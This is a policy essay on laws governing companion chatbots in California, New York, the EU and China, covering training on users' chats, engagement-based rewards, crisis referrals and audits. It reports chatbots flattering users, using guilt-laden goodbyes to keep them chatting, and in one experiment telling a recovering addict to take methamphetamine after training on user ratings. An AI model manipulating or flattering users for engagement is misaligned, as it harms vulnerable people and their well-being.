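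Some lawmakers would restrict how companies use children's chats, whatever the user agrees to. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, will limit what companies do with the personal information they gather from a child through a companion chatbot. From July 2027 they may not use it "for any purpose beyond what is necessary" to provide or maintain the service, protect safety or comply with the law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The law doesn't mention training. Training a new model hardly seems necessary to provide the existing service, but a company could argue that it is part of maintaining it. An earlier California bill, AB 1064, was clearer. As introduced, it required a parent's written consent before a company could train on a child's information, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

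A limit on how many chats each user contributes to training would stop a few heavy users from dominating the data. It would also make a differential privacy guarantee easier to give, and Jin and colleagues' results suggest that it might improve the chatbot. None of the companion laws discussed here requires such a limit. The limit would do less to stop a model from singling out a vulnerable group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Even with a limit of 20 messages each, they could supply 24 million examples, and Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data.

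### The conflict over crisis conversations

People in a suicidal or psychotic crisis write things they would least want a stranger to read or a model to memorise. Leaving these conversations out of training protects their privacy. But such conversations are rare and difficult, and a model trained without them may handle them badly. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) recommends training chatbots to detect signs of self-harm and direct users to professional help immediately, which requires examples of some kind. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same model trained with and without real crisis chats, so it is unknown how much leaving them out worsens a model's responses.

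Developers have three main alternatives:

| Source of examples | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chats that users donate | Real language, including long conversations | People may hold back their worst nights, and those who died cannot consent |
| Replies written by clinicians | Professional judgement about what helps | Slow and expensive, and clinicians disagree |
| Conversations invented by a model | Plentiful, and they need no private chats | They reflect the model's idea of distress |

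OpenAI had clinicians write the replies, which keeps users' approval from influencing the examples, but the disagreements in Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit suggest that the result depends on which clinicians the company asks. A model playing a patient for ten exchanges in an invented conversation doesn't reproduce months of nightly chats, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

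A company can reduce the conflict by limiting what it uses crisis chats for. A small team could use real chats to train a detector and to test each new version, while clinicians and consenting donors supply the examples of good replies. Anthropic limits its use of safety-flagged chats in roughly this way, and the safety exception in SB 1119 would probably allow this approach for children. Rewarding the model because a suicidal user pressed thumbs up or kept typing is much harder to defend, since neither shows that the reply helped.

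SB 1119 also requires a company to preserve relevant records for at least three years if it has notified a parent about an imminent threat, or knows that a child died or was seriously hurt because of the chats. The family may need these records in court. The company therefore keeps records of its most distressed young users, and only the law's limits on use stop it from training on them.

### What the training rewards

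The simplest limit would be to stop rewarding engagement. An early version of California's SB 243 proposed something similar and would have restricted chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the California Legislature. Lawmakers dropped both provisions before the bill passed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that designing for engagement is incompatible with users' well-being, because ordinary conversations end naturally and therapists leave time between sessions for patients to practise coping alone.

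State attorneys general also asked 13 companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", California Insider reports, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General. This separation would matter most when a company chooses which finished version of a model to release. A company that removes engagement from the reward but releases the version that brings people back most often is still selecting for engagement, as Meta did with its weekly tests.

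Some companies have policies against designing chatbots to maximise engagement. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares less about how long people spend on ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. Two months later, the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to a memo with a target for daily users, so it isn't clear which aim takes priority when they conflict. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, Anthropic instructs the model not to optimise for engagement or reliance, and asks it to help people who lean on it for emotional support to find other support. A system prompt from May 2025, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *Concepts in AI Governance* (2025), describes Claude as a model that "skips the flattery". Outsiders can test whether Claude behaves this way, but they can't tell from such documents how much users' ratings count in its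 training.

Companies can also give user ratings a secondary role, as Meta's engineers did by using them only to help rank candidate replies. The evidence that this protects users is mixed. Even a small weight on heart ratings made Meta AI write more farewells, and good average results can hide harm to a small group of users who consistently reward harmful replies.

A third proposal is to ask users for feedback later, which helped the simulated shoppers in *RLHS*. Timing may matter for companion chatbots too, since the appeal of warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial faded over the month. But later feedback only helps when people come to recognise the harm, and the users with false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study apparently had not recognised it.

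A company could also measure well-being directly by asking people about loneliness, sleep and time with others some weeks after they start using a new version. Kirk and colleagues' trial found a difference in emotional health of 0.06 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the company would need about 4,400 users of each version to respond. To detect it among vulnerable users who make up 2% of all users, it would need a random sample of about 220,000 people per version, even if everyone answered. Meta or OpenAI could survey that many people, but a small companion app could not.

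Such a survey would work better as a condition for releasing a chatbot than as a training reward. It can't show which of a thousand replies made someone feel worse, and a chatbot rewarded for good survey answers might learn to influence how users answer.

### Testing the people an average hides

A model can pass its tests on average and still respond badly to a few users, so researchers recommend reporting results separately for vulnerable user profiles. Kempermann and colleagues' user profiles and Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated patients show such tests are feasible. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot to children, but no such requirement covers lonely or depressed adults.

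Safety data and filters did not reliably remove the harm in Williams and colleagues' models, so auditors would ideally also check how a model replies to the prompts it was trained on, with users' stored memories in place. Only the company can give them that access. SB 1119 gives auditors "all documentation reasonably necessary" but doesn't clearly give them the model, the reward or the chats.

According to the California Legislature, amendments to SB 243 replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support as a result. SB 1119 brings outside audits back. The first are due by January 2029, with another every two years, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most companies that specialise in companion chatbots, given how little bidders offered for Character.AI's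 whole app.

Researchers can do some auditing without a company's help, as Chu and colleagues did when they estimated how three chatbots respond to distress. They note that companies rarely disclose the rewards they use in training, and that disclosed rewards often fail to predict how a chatbot behaves once people use it. An audit should therefore examine both the rewards and the chatbot's replies. China requires companion services to submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how the company processes training data and how long people use the service, so regulators can look at more than the company's policies.

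### What the finished chatbot may do

Protections for children depend on knowing which users are children. SB 1119 requires companies either to use an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store or to apply most of the child protections to everybody. New York's new law lets a company accept users' own statements about their age only if they say they are minors. Both avoid the problem Kentucky alleges at Character.AI, that children could get past the age check by entering a false date of birth. But adults also have to prove their age, which gives more information to a service that already holds their private conversations.

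Break reminders are popular with legislators because they are easy to add and don't require changes to the model. SB 243 requires one "at least every three hours" for users the company knows are minors, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use if someone shows signs of dependence. These reminders seem unlikely to help much. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial would not have reached either limit on an average day, and a widow who chats for ten minutes every night would never see a reminder, however much she depended on the chats.

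SB 1119 goes further for children. It sets default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. It also switches off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, memory of earlier conversations. A benefit from the time limits is plausible but untested, because none of the trials described above randomly assigned people to a limit on how long they could chat. Memory made almost no difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though its participants were adults.

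The evidence is better for limiting chatbots' claims to have feelings. SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from telling children that it has emotions, simulating romantic interest in them or using "excessive praise or flattery". Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots, which sometimes claimed to have feelings, increased attachment without making people less lonely. They varied several kinds of warmth together, so their trial didn't isolate the effect of those claims. *Frictionless Love* (2026) recommends stricter requirements for romantic companions than for other roles, because signs of addiction differed between roles.

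In China, when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This rule covers the guilt and unfinished hints that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps, and an inspector could test compliance by saying goodbye to a service a few hundred times. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which analyses teenagers' accounts on Reddit, proposes letting users inspect, correct or delete what a companion remembers, and pause or end the relationship.

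Referring users to human help is the most widely adopted limit and, unlike most of the others, also protects adults. SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Oregon's law also requires further intervention if a user continues to express such thoughts after the referral (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). California, Oregon and Washington require companies to report how many referrals they issue, but the count doesn't show whether users contacted the service or whether the chatbot discouraged them from doing so after the referral.

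A California bill, the PAUSE Act, would require a chatbot to stop replying after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours until a human moderator reviews the case, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This guarantees that a person looks at each case, but a slow review would leave someone in crisis without a reply. If 120,000 people triggered a pause each week (a tenth of the number OpenAI estimated were showing signs of suicidal planning) and each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 500 full-time moderators.

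### From SB 243 to the laws of 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled, to have a crisis protocol, and to meet extra duties towards known minors. Also in October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harm. These included putting validation of a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety, and optimising engagement in a way that overrode the other safeguards. Newsom wrote that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products.

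The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an experiment by Williams and colleagues and quotes a chatbot reply from it that tells a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. The analysis presents the reply as a sign of what can happen when a chatbot knows a user's habits. It omits that the researchers had trained the model on simulated users' ratings, a detail that would have supported a rule about training.

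Washington and Oregon passed chatbot laws in March 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's forbids "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as emotional appeals to chat longer or more often, according to Mondaq. Oregon's applies only to chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustain a personal dialogue, so a general assistant that never asks such questions may not be covered. Twelve states had passed consumer chatbot safety laws by July 2026, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

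Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). SB 1119 mostly requires reasonable measures to prevent harm, whereas AB 1064 demanded a chatbot that could not foreseeably cause harm. SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's duties towards known minors. The repeal has no delayed start, so it should take effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties begin in July. For those six months, California appears to have neither the old reminders for children nor the new limits.

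In 2025 New York passed a law on companion chatbots that requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, which takes effect the following January. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars companies from offering twelve kinds of unsafe feature unless they have established that the user is an adult. These include flattery, claims of human emotion and a personal relationship with the user. The first draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would also have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I". It would have let injured users sue, and courts would have presumed that a chatbot contributed to self-harm it had encouraged unless the company proved otherwise. The final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of algorithms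 trained on unlawfully obtained data.

LaCasse describes the states as acting in place of the federal government. The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

### Whether the EU's ban covers loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities only when these are "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

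Loneliness isn't on the list, and the European Commission decided in its 2025 guidelines on the Act's bans that it isn't a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a lawyer could still argue that living alone after a bereavement is a specific social situation. Some lonely people qualify on other grounds, because long-term depression can be a disability and "age" covers old people as well as children. The Commission suggested that the Act's separate ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), might cover lonely people who don't qualify. That ban forbids "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm, whoever the person is. The word "purposefully" seems to exclude a habit that nobody planned, but the Commission accepts that a system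 can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending it. Significant harm would probably be harder to prove, since the trials of up to four weeks found small average effects.

### How close the rules come to the training objective

None of these rules mentions a reward model or requires a company to disclose what its training rewards. Some come closer than others:

| Rule | Whom it protects | Closest provision | What it reaches |
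|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Children | No optimising of engagement that overrides safety guardrails | The chatbot's foreseeable behaviour |
| New York's 2026 law | Users not shown to be adults | No outputs that "optimize user engagement" over safety guardrails | Replies |
| SB 1119 | Children | No use of a child's data beyond what is necessary | Training data, probably |
| EU AI Act | People vulnerable on the listed grounds | No exploitation with harmful aim or effect | The system's aim and its effects |
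| China's companion rules | All users of companion services | No design that induces addiction or replaces social contact | Design, which could include the reward |

China's wording on designing chatbots to induce addiction is the broadest, because it arguably covers a company that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. The largest fine is only about $30,000, although the authorities can also suspend a service. In California or New York, a company may still train on an adult's private chats and reward every reply that keeps the adult writing, as long as it meets the duties on disclosure and crises. A legislature could close this gap by requiring companies to report which user reactions they use to train chatbots and choose between versions, and how much weight they give each one.

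### Objections from developers

A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued in its veto request, CCIA (2025), that AB 1064's definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. Its example was a chatbot whose tips on healthy eating help most people but could encourage disordered eating in someone whose eating disorder the model can't detect. The objection is sound, and Kempermann and colleagues' results support it, because the same advice was much less safe for some users than for others. It is a strong argument against requiring a chatbot to be incapable of harm and a weaker one against SB 1119's reasonable measures. It doesn't apply to a limit on the reward, because a company can follow that limit without knowing who is vulnerable.

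New York's law is easier to criticise as vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the line between ordinary responsiveness and prohibited behaviour is unclear. Some provisions could also make a chatbot less supportive. The law forbids unsolicited questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so a chatbot might not be allowed to ask a teenager who wants homework help at three in the morning whether something is wrong. It also forbids using mental health information that a minor disclosed more than twelve hours earlier, so a chatbot told of suicidal thoughts on Monday might have to ignore them on Wednesday. SB 1119 avoids this problem by allowing a chatbot to remember what it needs for a child's safety.

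The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* adds that poorer students, who use AI instead of a private tutor, would lose the most if companies withdrew their products. That risk is a reason to define the banned features narrowly, since a chatbot can tutor students without claiming to have feelings.

A company could keep learning from users' corrections but exclude their approval and engagement from training in emotional conversations, where these are the least reliable guide to quality. This could address another objection developers might raise, that chatbots would get worse without feedback from users. The company would need software to recognise emotional conversations, like the software OpenAI needs for its ad rules.

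### Objections from adults who value companions

Many adults use companions by choice and don't want protection from them. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that even highly engaged users resist fully integrating chatbots into their social lives. It recommends that companies present emotional use as a common and healthy way of coping, and offer optional prompts that show users how the companion has helped them. People who see their companion as a healthy way of coping may find compulsory warnings insulting. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says such bills "seek to regulate loneliness". Sudden changes to a companion can also hurt users. Some of the teenagers whose accounts appear in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* were distressed when a companion's memory or availability changed.

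Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) argues that companion chatbots are unsafe and defective as substitutes for human relationships, especially for young people. The evidence doesn't support such a broad claim for adults. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it considers design that maximises engagement a legitimate concern.

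The objection is strong against limits on what an adult can see and choose, such as a warm character or a romantic story. It is weaker against limits on chatbots' attempts to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. One participant in *Engagement-Optimized Care* had learned about these manipulative goodbyes and was drifting away from companion apps because of them. The objection is weakest against limits on the reward used in training. The widow can decide that she wants a companion that misses her, but she can't weigh how strongly its training rewarded keeping her engaged, because the company doesn't tell her.
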